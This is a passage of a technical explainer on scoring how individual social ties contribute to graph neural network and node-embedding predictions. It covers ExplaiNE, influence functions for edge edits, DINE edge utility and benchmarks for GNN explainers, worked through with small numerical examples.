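| GAtt | Attention that reaches the person | 1 | Attention weights |

Removing a tie directly shows what the model would predict without it, and no other method has an advantage for that question. Ranking all of a person's ties is harder because ties can be redundant. Shapley values are the most defensible choice for a ranking when the person has few ties or when only the model's outputs are available, as with a model behind a company's interface. For thousands of ties, Integrated Gradients is the computationally practical substitute, although it requires running the model on ties that are only partly present.

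GNNExplainer suits a user who wants a short list of ties that would be enough on their own to produce the prediction, and PGExplainer suits one who wants such lists for a whole population. The sign of the gradient is worth trying first, because it takes much less computation and, based on the results of He and colleagues, may give nearly the same list. Someone who wants to know how easily a prediction could have been different needs a counterfactual search, though a failed search doesn't prove the prediction is robust. GAtt makes sense only for attention-based models, mainly as a quick first pass.

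One method can also narrow down the ties that another tests. Checking every pair among 5,000 ties for redundancy would take about 12.5 million runs, but checking only the pairs among the 50 ties that Integrated Gradients scores highest would take 1,225. Removing ties one at a time would be the wrong way to choose the shortlist, because it would give redundant ties like Ben's and Cem's a score of zero.

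## Scoring ties when the model works from node embeddings

If the model works from node embeddings, the explainers for GNNs would give all of Ana's ties a score of 0, because changing the network after the embedding is fitted doesn't alter her vector. To score a tie, we instead have to trace how it affects her vector when the embedding is fitted, and how that changes the prediction.

Park and Neville (2023), in *Generating Post-hoc Explanations for Skip-gram-based Node Embeddings*, point out that GNNExplainer and similar methods compare a model's label predictions on different parts of the network, but DeepWalk and LINE don't predict labels. Backpropagation doesn't solve this problem, because DeepWalk and LINE learn from sampled walks and pairs, and following the gradient through all their combinations is intractable. Park and Neville's method scores people instead of ties. It looks for the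 people whose ties between clusters matter most to the embedding as a whole, so it doesn't explain why the model made a certain prediction about Ana.

### Refitting without the tie

The direct way is to delete the tie, learn the embedding again and compare the predictions. Write $A$ for the adjacency matrix, $X^*(A)$ for the vectors that the embedding method learns from it, and $g$ for the output computed from those vectors. The score is then

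$$s(e)=g\big(X^*(A)\big)-g\big(X^*(A\setminus e)\big).$$

This takes one new embedding per tie. Lüken and colleagues report that the median resident in the Dutch population network has 61 contacts, so scoring one resident's ties would typically mean embedding 17.4 million people 62 times, including the original embedding.

The result can also be unreliable. An embedding method searches for vectors that maximise an objective, and that objective can have many local optima, which are sets of vectors that no small change improves. Kang, Lijffijt and De Bie (2019) point out in *ExplaiNE* that removing a single tie can change the objective so much that training ends at an entirely different optimum, even if it starts from the original vectors. The difference between the two predictions then mostly reflects the change of optimum, and Kang and colleagues call such a result "erratic and hard to interpret".

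Averaging over many refits would reduce the noise, but the effect of one tie is usually small. Suppose Ana's predicted probability varies between refits with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the tie to Ben changes it by 0.005. Reducing the standard error of the difference to half the effect would take about 800 embeddings with the tie and 800 without it.

### Weakening a tie very slightly

ExplaiNE avoids the jump by computing how the prediction would change if a tie became very slightly weaker. Kang and colleagues developed it for link prediction, so the output $g_{ij}$ is the predicted probability of a tie between persons $i$ and $j$. For a small enough change, the best vectors move only a little, and calculus gives the direction and rate of that movement without refitting.

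An artificial embedding that gives each person a single number illustrates the idea. Suppose Ana's contacts are Ben, at 4, and Cem and Dia, both at 1. The method places Ana where the sum of squared distances to her contacts, weighted by the strength of each tie, is smallest. If all three ties have strength 1, that position is the average, 2. There, Ben pulls her up by 4 − 2 = 2, and Cem and Dia each pull her down by 1, so the pulls cancel out.

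If Ben's tie weakens by a small amount $\delta$, the upward pull drops by $2\delta$, and Ana moves down until the pulls balance again. Because she has three contacts, each unit she moves changes the total pull by 3, so she moves by $2\delta/3$. Her position therefore changes at a rate of 2/3 per unit of Ben's tie strength. If the output rises by 0.1 for each unit she moves up, the tie's score is 0.1 × 2/3, or about 0.067.

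For a real embedding the steps are the same, with matrices in place of numbers. Let $\mathcal L(A,X)$ be the objective that the embedding method maximises, and let $F$ be its gradient with respect to the vectors. At an optimum the gradient is zero:

$$F\big(A,X^*(A)\big)=0.$$

This is the optimality condition, and it corresponds to the balance of pulls on Ana. If the network changes slightly, the best vectors must change so that the condition still holds. Differentiating both sides with respect to the strength $a_{kl}$ of a tie between persons $k$ and $l$ gives

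$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_{kl}}+H\,\frac{\partial X^*}{\partial a_{kl}}=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\partial X^*}{\partial a_{kl}}=-H^{-1}\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_{kl}}.$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the objective with respect to the vectors. This step is justified by the implicit function theorem, which guarantees that if $F$ is smooth and $H$ is invertible, the optimum can shift continuously in exactly one way as the tie strengths change. In the artificial example, $H$ is −3 and $\partial F/\partial a$ is 2, which gives 2/3 again.

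The chain rule then turns the movement of the vectors into a change in the prediction:

$$s(k,l)=\frac{\partial g_{ij}}{\partial a_{kl}}=-\nabla_X g_{ij}^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_{kl}}.$$

A positive score means that the tie supports the prediction, so weakening the tie would lower the predicted probability, while a negative score means that the tie works against the prediction. The same formula can score two people who have no tie, in which case the score shows how the prediction would change if a weak tie formed between them.

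The embedding method has to meet two conditions. Its objective must make sense for ties of fractional strength, even if the recorded ties are all 0 or 1, and Kang and colleagues find that many methods satisfy this. The objective's Hessian must also be invertible. It isn't if the objective depends only on distances between the node vectors, because shifting every vector by the same amount then leaves the objective unchanged. In such cases Kang and colleagues use a pseudo-inverse, which is equivalent to adding a vanishingly small penalty on the length of the vectors.

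### Moving only one person's vector

The exact formula is too slow for most social networks. With $n$ people and $d$ embedding dimensions, the Hessian has $nd$ rows and columns, and solving the equations takes on the order of $(nd)^3$ steps. For 10,000 people and 32 dimensions, there are 320,000 unknowns.

Kang and colleagues therefore score only the existing ties of one of the two people, $i$, and assume that weakening such a tie moves only that person's vector. Everyone else, including $j$, stays in place. The score becomes

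$$s(i,k)\approx-\nabla_{x_i}g_{ij}^{\top}\,H_i^{-1}\,\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial a_{ik}},$$

where $x_i$ is person $i$'s vector, $F_i$ is the part of the gradient that belongs to it, and $H_i$ is a Hessian with only $d$ rows and columns. The inversion now takes about $d^3$ steps regardless of the size of the network.

The reason for considering only $i$'s own ties is that a tie between $i$ and $k$ affects these two people directly and anyone else only indirectly. To check this, Kang and colleagues used a network of characters from the *Game of Thrones* books. For each of 100 characters, they computed the exact scores of the pairs that include the character and of an equal number of randomly chosen pairs that do not. The pairs that include the character had an average score of 0.005, and the other pairs averaged less than a millionth.

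That comparison is less informative than it looks, because most random pairs are far away from both people in the predicted tie. The ties of $j$ should be compared separately, since moving either person closer to the other raises the probability. Kang and colleagues leave out $j$'s ties partly because a person is likely to find their own ties a more meaningful explanation. This suits a friend recommendation shown to Ana, but an analyst who wants to know why the model links two people should score both people's ties.

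### Conditional Network Embedding and its geometry

Kang and colleagues work the formula out in full for Conditional Network Embedding (CNE), a method they had published earlier. CNE estimates the probability of a tie from two things: a prior probability $\pi_{ij}$, typically based on how many contacts the two people have, and the distance between their vectors. It assumes that distances follow one bell-shaped curve for pairs with a tie and a wider one for pairs without, and combines them by Bayes' rule:

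$$P_{ij}=\frac{\pi_{ij}\,N_{\sigma_1}(\|x_i-x_j\|)}{\pi_{ij}\,N_{\sigma_1}(\|x_i-x_j\|)+(1-\pi_{ij})\,N_{\sigma_2}(\|x_i-x_j\|)}.$$

$N_\sigma$ is a half-normal distribution with spread $\sigma$, and $\sigma_2$ is larger than $\sigma_1$. The closer two people's embeddings are, the more likely a tie is. The embedding method supplies this probability itself, so no separate classifier is needed.

CNE chooses the vectors that make the recorded network most probable. With $\gamma=1/\sigma_1^2-1/\sigma_2^2$, the optimality condition for person $i$ is

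$$\gamma\sum_{l\neq i}(x_i-x_l)(P_{il}-a_{il})=0.$$

Each term acts like a force on person $i$. A recorded tie ($a_{il}=1$) pulls $i$ towards person $l$, and a missing tie ($a_{il}=0$) pushes them apart. The pull is strongest when the model assigns the tie a low probability, and the push is strongest when it assigns a high one. The embedding stops changing when the forces on each person cancel out.

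From this condition, the three factors of the approximate score follow directly:

$$\nabla_{x_i}g_{ij}=\gamma P_{ij}(1-P_{ij})(x_j-x_i),\qquad \frac{\partial F_i}{\partial a_{ik}}=\gamma(x_k-x_i),$$

$$H_i=\gamma I\sum_{l\neq i}(P_{il}-a_{il})-\gamma^2\sum_{l\neq i}P_{il}(1-P_{il})(x_i-x_l)(x_i-x_l)^{\top}.$$

Putting them together gives the closed form:

$$s(i,k)=\gamma^2P_{ij}(1-P_{ij})\;(x_j-x_i)^{\top}\,(-H_i)^{-1}\,(x_k-x_i).$$

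Without the matrix in the middle, the score is the dot product of two vectors, one from $i$ to the predicted contact $j$ and the other from $i$ to the existing contact $k$. It is positive if the angle between them is less than 90°, zero if it is exactly 90°, and negative if it is greater. Among contacts in $j$'s direction, those farther from $i$ score higher because the pull of a tie grows with distance.

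Suppose that CNE predicts a tie between Ana and a new person, Eva. Ana is at (0, 0) and Eva at (2, 1), with Ben at (2, 0), Cem at (0, 3) and Dia at (−1, 0). Other people, whose positions don't matter here, keep the forces on Ana in balance. The dot products are 4 for Ben, 3 for Cem and −2 for Dia. Ben's tie therefore supports the prediction most, and Dia's tie pulls Ana away from Eva.

The matrix $-H_i$ describes how strongly Ana's position resists being moved in each direction. Resistance is high in directions with many people for whom the model's probability $P_{il}$ is close to 1/2, because $P_{il}(1-P_{il})$ is largest there. If resistance is four times as high horizontally as vertically, the horizontal parts of the dot products shrink to a quarter. Ben's score falls to 1 and Dia's to −0.5, while Cem's stays at 3. Cem now ranks first, although Ben lies in a direction closer to Eva's.

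The factor $P_{ij}(1-P_{ij})$ is the same for all of Ana's ties, so it doesn't affect their order, but it does affect comparisons between predictions. The factor is about 0.01 at a predicted probability of 0.99, compared with 0.25 at 0.5. Scores for a nearly certain prediction are therefore small, even if removing a tie altogether would change the prediction substantially. GNN gradients have the same weakness when the output is saturated.

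Kang and colleagues illustrate the method on a well-known karate club friendship network with 34 members and 78 ties. In a two-dimensional CNE embedding, member 33 has a high probability of a tie with member 24. ExplaiNE gives positive scores to member 33's ties with contacts that pull 33 closer to 24. Other contacts pull 33 away from 24, and weakening those ties would raise the predicted probability.

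### Accuracy and run time of the approximation

To see how much accuracy the approximation loses, Kang and colleagues compared it with the exact formula on the *Game of Thrones* network, which has 796 characters and 2,823 ties. Two characters have a tie if they are mentioned within 15 words of each other in the first five books. For each character, they took a predicted tie and ranked the character's existing ties by each version of the score.

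The same tie ranked first in all 796 cases, and the five highest-ranked ties were the same in 789. Some of this agreement is to be expected, because a character with only one contact has only one possible ranking, and the average character in this network has about seven contacts. Kang and colleagues therefore broke the results down by number of contacts and still found almost complete agreement.

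They then compared complete rankings using the normalised Kendall distance, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in opposite orders. It is 0 for identical rankings and averages about 0.5 for unrelated ones. The approximate ranking averaged a distance of 0.05 from the exact ranking, compared with 0.51 for random rankings. The paper's supplement gives 0.008 and 0.49 for what appears to be the same comparison, but in either case the approximate and exact rankings are nearly identical.

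The difference in run time is enormous. The following times are averages for explaining one randomly chosen pair on an ordinary desktop processor.

| Network | Nodes | Dimensions | Exact score | Approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karate club | 34 | 2 | 0.03 seconds | 0.0002 seconds |
| *Game of Thrones* | 796 | 2 | 64 seconds | 0.0004 seconds |
| *Game of Thrones* | 796 | 8 | 25 minutes | 0.001 seconds |
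| Film ratings | 2,625 | 16 | About 19 days (estimate) | 0.007 seconds |
| Research co-authors | 23,359 | 32 | Out of memory | 0.02 seconds |

These results justify using the approximation instead of the exact derivative, at least for CNE with two dimensions. Kang and colleagues compared the two derivatives only with each other, so the results don't show whether either one predicts what a refit without the tie would give. They also compared the explanations with information about co-authors and film genres, which tests whether the scores are sensible but not whether the derivative matches a refit.

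### From a weaker tie to a missing one

A derivative describes an infinitesimal change, but most readers of a tie score want to know what would happen without the tie. In the artificial example, the derivative for Ben's tie is 2/3, so extrapolating to full removal puts Ana at 2 − 2/3, or about 1.33. Her actual position without Ben would be 1, the average of Cem and Dia. The extrapolation underestimates her movement by a third because it doesn't account for the greater influence each remaining tie has once Ben's is removed.

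In this simple case, the error shrinks as the number of contacts grows. With $n$ contacts, the true movement is $n/(n-1)$ times the extrapolated one, so it is less than 2% larger for someone with 61 contacts but twice as large for someone with two. A real embedding has further sources of error. Removing the only tie between two groups may let them drift far apart, and the slope at full strength does not predict this. Derivatives also add up across ties, so they can't show that each of two ties matters only when the other is gone.

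When applied to CNE, ExplaiNE also leaves out a tie's effect on the prior probability $\pi_{ij}$. This prior can depend on how many contacts each person has, and removing a tie lowers that number for both people it connects. The closed form keeps the prior fixed, so its score covers only the tie's effect on the embeddings.

The derivation also assumes that training has reached an optimum. DeepWalk and LINE learn from random samples and stop after a set number of rounds, so the gradient is usually close to zero but not exactly zero. Kang and colleagues still derive a version for LINE, in which the tie's strength also affects the number of contacts and the total number of ties. They give only an outline for DeepWalk, because DeepWalk's objective approaches a closed-form expression only as sampling increases. All of their experiments use CNE.

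The same chain rule could score ties for a prediction about a person instead of a predicted tie. If a logistic regression with weights $\beta$ computes Ana's probability $p$ of voting from her vector, her tie to contact $k$ would get

$$s(i,k)\approx p(1-p)\,\beta^{\top}(-H_i)^{-1}\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial a_{ik}}.$$

The formula measures how far the tie moves Ana's vector in the direction the classifier associates with voting. It keeps $\beta$ fixed, whereas a complete refit would also retrain the classifier on the new vectors. The formula also needs a classifier with a smooth output. A classifier made of decision trees changes its output in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and all ties would score 0.

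### Influence functions for edges in GNN training

A similar calculation applies to GNNs when we want to know what the model would have predicted if it had been trained without a tie. The GNN methods in the previous section keep the trained parameters fixed, but a tie affects a GNN's prediction both by carrying messages at prediction time and by influencing the parameters during training.

Influence functions, which come from statistics, estimate how a fitted model's parameters would change if one observation were missing. Like ExplaiNE, they multiply a gradient by an inverse Hessian. *Characterizing the Influence of Graph Elements* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) adapts them to ties. Removing a tie changes the numbers that the model computes for everyone nearby, so the paper treats the removal as replacing those people's training examples with altered ones. It uses a GNN without nonlinear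 functions between its layers, whose training objective is convex and therefore has no inferior local optima. It also proves a bound on the error, which is tighter when the penalty on large parameters is higher and when the removal changes people's numbers less.

Most GNNs don't have a convex objective. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks*, extend the approach to them and include both effects of a tie. Let $f$ be the quantity of interest, $\theta^*$ the trained parameters and $\epsilon$ a small change in the weight of the tie. Then

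$$\frac{df}{d\epsilon}=\underbrace{\nabla_\theta f^{\top}\frac{\partial\theta^*}{\partial\epsilon}}_{\text{parameter shift}}+\underbrace{\frac{\partial f}{\partial A}\frac{\partial A}{\partial\epsilon}}_{\text{message propagation}}.$$

The message term is the edge gradient from the previous section, up to a constant. On a citation network, Heo and colleagues found that the two terms were similar in size but only weakly correlated, so an edge gradient for a fixed GNN can be a poor guide to what would happen after retraining. A classifier that works only from node embeddings has no message term, so a tie affects its predictions only through the fitting.

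To deal with local optima, Heo and colleagues consider a model that starts from the trained parameters and adjusts to the edited network, rather than one that is fully retrained. Penalties for moving far from the original parameters or outputs keep the model near its original optimum. This also replaces the Hessian with a matrix that is always invertible. The method can also estimate the effect of adding a tie.

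For a four-layer GCN on the citation network, the estimates had correlations of up to 0.95 with the measured effects, while an earlier influence function reached only 0.09 and 0.14 on two of the measures. However, Heo and colleagues measured the effects for their own method by fine-tuning with the penalties just described, and those for the earlier method by retraining on the edited network. The correlation of 0.95 shows that the estimates predict the results of this fine-tuning well, but it isn't evidence that they predict the results of retraining from scratch equally well.

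Heo and colleagues tested the estimates more directly by using them to improve networks before training. When they edited the ties estimated to reduce the error on validation data, test accuracy on the citation network rose from 81.0% to 82.1%, compared with 81.1% after random deletions. On two other networks, the gains were 0.3 and 0.8 percentage points, about the size of the variation between runs. The estimates also become less accurate when many ties change at once. With 100 simultaneous insertions, the correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.84.

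All of these outcomes are properties of the whole model, such as its average error. In the formula, $f$ could also be Ana's predicted vote, but a single prediction may respond less smoothly than an average, and Heo and colleagues didn't test this use.

### DINE: giving each dimension a part of the network

The methods described so far need the objective of the embedding or of the GNN. Another line of work starts from the finished vectors and tries to interpret each dimension. *DINE* (Piaggesi, Khosla and colleagues, 2023) explains a dimension by the set of ties it helps to reconstruct, which might correspond to a school, a village or a group of colleagues.

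Ordinary embeddings don't lend themselves to this, because their dimensions tend to overlap. One community may be spread over ten dimensions, and each dimension may play a part in many communities. DINE (short for Dimension-based Interpretable Node Embedding) therefore converts existing vectors into new ones with a small neural network called an autoencoder. It compresses or rewrites its input in a hidden layer and then reconstructs the input from that layer:

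$$h(v)=\sigma(W_0v+b_0),\qquad \tilde v=W_1h(v)+b_1.$$

Here $v$ is a person's original vector, $h(v)$ is the new one, and $\tilde v$ is the reconstruction. The function $\sigma$ keeps every new value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the sum of three losses:

$$\mathcal L=\text{reconstruction error}+\mathcal L_{orth}+\mathcal L_{size}.$$

The reconstruction error keeps the information from the original embedding. The orthogonality loss discourages two dimensions from highlighting the same people. For each dimension $d$ and person $v$, DINE computes

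$$P_{d,v}=\frac1K\,h_d(v)\sum_u h_d(u),$$

where $K$ is the number of new dimensions and the sum runs over everyone in the network. It then compares the products of the rows of $P$ with an identity matrix, which has zeros for every pair of different dimensions. Because the sum is the same for every $v$, DINE computes it once per dimension and never has to build a table of all pairs of people.

On its own, the orthogonality loss could be low if one dimension did all the work. The size loss prevents this. If $p_d$ is the share of the total pairwise products that belongs to dimension $d$, the loss is

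$$\mathcal L_{size}=\log K+\sum_d p_d\log p_d,$$

which is 0 when all dimensions have equal shares and rises as one of them takes over.

The conversion usually reduces predictive power only a little, if at all. Piaggesi and colleagues hid a tenth of the ties in each of five networks and measured how often a real tie scored higher than a pair without one. With DeepWalk vectors processed by DINE, this rate was lower than with the original vectors on three networks, by 0.002 to 0.032, and higher on the other two, by 0.057 and 0.092. DINE also took less time to train than DeepWalk. Piaggesi and colleagues checked separately whether the new dimensions correspond to communities in the network.

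*Disentangled and Self-Explainable Node Representation Learning* (2024) trains a GNN encoder so that each embedding dimension corresponds to a local part of the network. The dot product of two people's vectors then reflects how far they belong to the same communities. This removes the need to convert the embeddings afterwards, but it doesn't help explain an embedding that already exists.

### Edge utility

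To find the ties that belong to a dimension, Piaggesi and colleagues compute an edge utility for every tie and every dimension. They start from the average product of two people's values:

$$\Delta=\frac1K\sum_{q=1}^K u_qv_q,$$

where $u$ and $v$ are now the vectors of the two people. DeepWalk-style methods treat a large dot product as a sign of a tie, so a large average means that the embedding reconstructs the tie well. The utility of dimension $d$ is the average over all dimensions minus the average over all dimensions except $d$:

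$$\mu_d(u,v)=\frac1K\sum_{q}u_qv_q-\frac1{K-1}\sum_{q\neq d}u_qv_q.$$

This looks like occlusion, but what it removes is a dimension. The tie stays where it is, and so do the vectors.

A little algebra makes the formula easier to read. Write $p_d=u_dv_d$ for the product on the chosen dimension and $m$ for the mean product on the others, whose sum is therefore $(K-1)m$. Then

$$\mu_d=\frac{p_d+(K-1)m}{K}-m=\frac{p_d-m}{K}.$$

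Edge utility is the product on this dimension minus the mean product on the others, divided by the number of dimensions.

If two people have the vectors $u=(0.9,\,0.2,\,0.1,\,0.1)$ and $v=(0.8,\,0.3,\,0.1,\,0.2)$, the products of their entries in each dimension are 0.72, 0.06, 0.01 and 0.02. For the first dimension, the mean of the other three products is 0.03, so the utility is (0.72 − 0.03)/4 = 0.1725. The utilities of the remaining dimensions are about −0.048, −0.064 and −0.061.

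These four numbers add up to 0, as they do for every tie, because each product is added once in its own dimension's utility and subtracted once in total, spread across the utilities of the other dimensions. Edge utility therefore compares dimensions with each other and doesn't measure how similar two people are overall. A pair has a utility of 0 on every dimension whether its products are all 1 or all 0.

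It also explains why overlapping dimensions are a problem. If the second dimension were a copy of the first, both products would be 0.72, and the utility of the first dimension would fall from 0.1725 to 0.1175 even though the two people's values on it stayed the same. Piaggesi and colleagues acknowledge that the measure gets worse when dimensions depend on each other. They chose it in place of Shapley values over dimensions because it takes less computation, but it counts only what a dimension contributes when it is added last.

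Unlike ExplaiNE's score, the formula contains no outcome, such as votes or income. It doesn't include a classifier either. The outcome affects only which dimension the analyst chooses. If a study of voting and a study of income use the same dimension because their classifiers rely on it, each tie has the same utility in both. A high utility therefore can't by itself support the claim that a tie changed a prediction.

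The formula doesn't even use the tie, only the two people's vectors. It gives a number for Ben and Cem, who don't know each other, just as it does for Ana and Ben. Utility therefore describes how two people resemble each other in the finished embedding, while ExplaiNE estimates how much the tie contributed to their positions in it. A tie can have high utility but little influence on the embedding, for example if the two people share so many contacts that their vectors would be close without the tie.

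### Why a negative utility is ambiguous

After DINE's conversion, all values lie between 0 and 1, which makes a large positive utility fairly easy to interpret. The product of two people's values on a dimension can be 0.72 only if both values are at least 0.72. With untransformed embeddings, two negative values can also give a positive product.

Two people can get the same negative utility for their tie whether they match on a dimension or differ on it. If both have a value of 0, their product is 0. If one has a 1 and the other a 0, the product is also 0, although they are as far apart on the dimension as possible. If the other products have the same mean $m$ in both cases, both ties get a utility of $-m/K$. The following table uses four dimensions and a mean of 0.03 for the other three products.

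| Values on the chosen dimension | Product | Edge utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 0.2425 |
| 0.9 and 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.1725 |
| 0.3 and 0.1 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 0 | −0.0075 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | −0.0075 |

The table also shows that the scale is lopsided. No utility can be lower than $-m/K$, so if the other products are small, negative utilities all fall just below 0. Piaggesi and colleagues rely on this during training. They show that utility is approximately $p_d/K$ when there are many dimensions and the total dot product doesn't grow with their number. This approximation is never negative because it drops the term that makes some utilities negative.

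Piaggesi and colleagues use only positive utilities to define the part of the network that belongs to a dimension, and leave negative ones to future work. Lüken and colleagues, who apply edge utility to voting, use both positive and negative utilities. By their definition, a utility can be negative because the two people have dissimilar values on the chosen dimension. An analyst can't tell such a pair from two people who are both low on the dimension by the utility alone, and has to look up their separate values.

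## Checking scores against a structure known in advance

When two explainers rank Ana's ties differently, the rankings alone don't show which explainer is right. Researchers have built artificial networks in which they know which ties determine the labels. They put a small pattern, called a motif, into a random network, make the labels depend on it, train a model and check whether the explainer gives the motif's ties the highest scores. This check is valid only if the trained model relies on the motif.

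### The house benchmark

The most common version of this check comes from the paper that introduced GNNExplainer. As Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, a random network of 300 nodes receives 80 "houses", each attached to a random node. A house is a square with a triangle on top, sharing one side, so it has five nodes and six ties. Extra random ties, one for every ten nodes, add noise.

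The model must classify each node as the top, a shoulder or a bottom corner of a house, or as outside any house. The explainer then scores the ties that can affect the model's prediction for that node, and the six ties of the node's own house count as correct. A companion benchmark attaches 80 six-node cycles to a tree-shaped network, and the model must classify each node as part of a cycle or not.

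### Why rare ties call for precision

Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 ties within the model's reach are important. An explainer finds 9 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other 990. Its recall, the share of important ties that it finds, is 90%. Its precision, the share of flagged ties that are important, is much lower:

$$\frac{9}{9+0.05\times 990}\approx 0.15.$$

About 85% of the flagged ties are wrong, even though both error rates look small.

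Many papers report the area under the ROC curve (ROC AUC), which hides this problem. Shin and colleagues used this measure, which is how often an important tie scores higher than an unimportant one. If the explainer in the example gave all flagged ties one score and all others a lower one, its ROC AUC would be about 0.93. The area under the precision-recall curve (PR AUC) summarises the precision at each level of recall. A random ranking gets about 0.5 on ROC AUC but only about 0.01 on PR AUC here, because 1% of the ties are important.

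Himmelhuber and colleagues computed both for GNNExplainer, along with the recall when it keeps the 6 or the 20 highest-scored ties.

| Node explained | ROC AUC | PR AUC | Recall, 6 ties kept | Recall, 20 ties kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top of a house | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| Shoulder | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| Bottom corner | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Cycle node | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.97 |

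For shoulders, the ROC AUC is nearly perfect, but the PR AUC is 0.51. Keeping 20 ties raises the recall, but at most 6 of them can belong to the house, so the precision can't exceed 30%.

The usual choice of six ties also reveals part of the answer, because the experimenter takes that number from the size of the house. For a real prediction, nobody knows the right number. Even when the number is chosen this way, the six ties often fail to reproduce the model's output. When the model received only those ties, it predicted a different class for 66% of the top nodes.

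### When the model doesn't use the motif

Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer argue in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021) that benchmarks that check scores against a structure known in advance can mark a correct explanation as wrong. Chaszczewicz describes their objections in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023).

If every network contains either motif A or motif B, a model can learn to detect only B and predict A whenever B is absent. No explainer can then find motif A in the model's reasoning, because the model doesn't use it. *DT+GNN* (2022) shows this in a GNN built from decision trees, whose rules a person can read. In a task with houses and cycles, the model learned to detect only houses and treated cycles as "not houses". The explanations matched the planted motif for houses but not for cycles.

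Part of a motif may also be enough for a correct prediction. Himmelhuber and colleagues gave a trained GNN different pieces of the house around a left shoulder node. With only the triangle or only the square, the GNN predicted the right class in nearly all cases, with about as little uncertainty as with the whole house. The triangle contains three of the six ties, so if a model relied only on the triangle, a correct explanation would have a recall of only 0.50. GNNExplainer's recall of 0.51 for shoulder nodes is therefore weak evidence against it.

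For top nodes, the house hardly helped the model. The average entropy of the prediction was 1.21 with the house and 1.25 with the node alone. Himmelhuber and colleagues suggest testing several candidate motifs on the trained model and using the one that gives the most certain correct prediction as the reference explanation. This requires a separate benchmark for each model, which is more work but avoids assuming that every model uses the whole house.

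An explainer can also score well without using the model. The planted ties lie close to the node in question, so a rule that picks the nearest ties will find many of them. Personalised PageRank, which ranks nodes by how often random walks from a given node visit them, is another such rule. Chaszczewicz reports that simple baselines of this kind almost always beat the purpose-built explainers on the original artificial networks. A high score on those networks is therefore weak evidence for an explainer unless it also beats these baselines.

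Finally, a model that classifies many nodes wrongly has not learned the motif, so an explainer that correctly identifies what the model uses will give results that differ from the benchmark. This can also happen with an accurate model, since the house model can be accurate while using only the triangle.

*Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment* (2023) tests explainers on a model deliberately trained to be biased. The experimenters tune each explainer on a clean model and then apply it to the biased one. A good explainer should expose the bias, even though it is the wrong reason for the label. PGExplainer failed to expose it. This matters for models of society because an analyst may want to know whether a model relies on a misleading pattern in the data.

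### Better artificial networks

Faber and colleagues still recommend artificial networks, as long as the design rules out these alternatives. They built three benchmarks, called infection, community and saturation. According to Chaszczewicz, no method did well on all three. The gradient methods had mixed results, and the two explainers made specifically for graphs, GNNExplainer and PGM-Explainer, performed poorly.

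Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, offer a more flexible solution. Their GraphXAI library includes a generator, ShapeGGen, that produces networks with different sizes, degrees of homophily and motifs. It also allows for several valid explanations of one prediction. If $\zeta$ is the set of valid explanations and $M^p$ is the explainer's answer, the accuracy is

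$$\max_{M^g\in\zeta}\ \frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN},$$

where $TP$ counts the correctly flagged ties, $FP$ the wrongly flagged ones and $FN$ the missed ones. The fraction is known as the Jaccard index.

The model predicts that Ana will vote if at least one of her contacts did. Her ties to Ben and Cem are each a valid explanation, so an explainer that returns either one gets an accuracy of 1. An explainer that returns both gets 1/2, because the second tie counts as a false alarm. The measure therefore favours methods that look for a small sufficient set, such as GNNExplainer, and penalises those that divide credit between redundant ties, such as Shapley values.

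Agarwal and colleagues tested eight explainers, keeping the top 25% of scores in each case. On the generated networks, SubgraphX did best on average, with about two and a half times the accuracy of the other methods. SubgraphX selects a group of nodes and returns all ties among them, and scores for nodes were more reliable than scores for ties, so the ranking of methods may not apply to ties. Chaszczewicz adds that gradient methods did best when the same researchers used three real datasets.

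The benchmark's best-known finding is that explainers fail when the planted explanation is large. This result doesn't measure the overlap with the planted ties. It compares the model's output on the full input, $f(S)$, with its output on the part that the explainer kept, $f(S')$:

$$\text{unfaithfulness}=1-\exp\big(-KL(f(S)\,\|\,f(S'))\big).$$

$KL$ measures the difference between two probability distributions, so an unfaithfulness of 0 means that the model's output didn't change. The average was 0.75 for networks with houses and about 60% lower for networks with triangles. Houses may make the model harder to explain, or keeping a fixed quarter of the input may remove more of what the model needs when the motif is larger, and the experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

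Homophily made a similar difference. Explanations were 56% more faithful when the planted explanation connected similar nodes than when it connected dissimilar ones. This should help with the many social networks that are homophilous. But a model of voting might rely on ties between dissimilar people, such as those with different levels of education, and explainers did worse on ties of that kind.

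The choice of benchmark can determine which method scores best. Longa and colleagues tested twelve explainers on eight GNN architectures and six designed datasets, and Chaszczewicz reports that the best method changed with the dataset and that some methods worked only for certain architectures. Tortorella (2025) objects that generated networks are too easy and make explainers look better than they are, while realistic benchmarks are too scarce for stable comparisons. Tortorella proposes constructing known answers within real networks, using an algorithm that sorts nodes by the pattern of ties around them.

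### A model whose important ties are known

All of these designs try to make a trained model use the planted motif. Nerini, Bonchi and Panisson (2025), in *A True-to-the-model Benchmark for Edge-level Attributions of GNN Explainers*, remove the guesswork by writing the model by hand. Their GNN imitates label propagation, a method that gives each person the majority label among their contacts. A voter starts with the numbers $(1,0)$, a non-voter with $(0,1)$ and a person with no known label with $(0,0)$. One layer computes

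$$H_v=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{u\in N(v)}X_uW\Big),\qquad W=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix},$$

and the output is $\sigma(H_v\cdot w)$ with $w=(1,-1)$.

For Ana, the messages from Ben, Cem and Dia add up to $(2,1)$. Multiplying by $W$ gives $(1,-1)$, the ReLU turns this into $(1,0)$, and the output is $\sigma(1)$, or about 0.73. The model predicts that Ana will vote because voters outnumber non-voters among her contacts by one.

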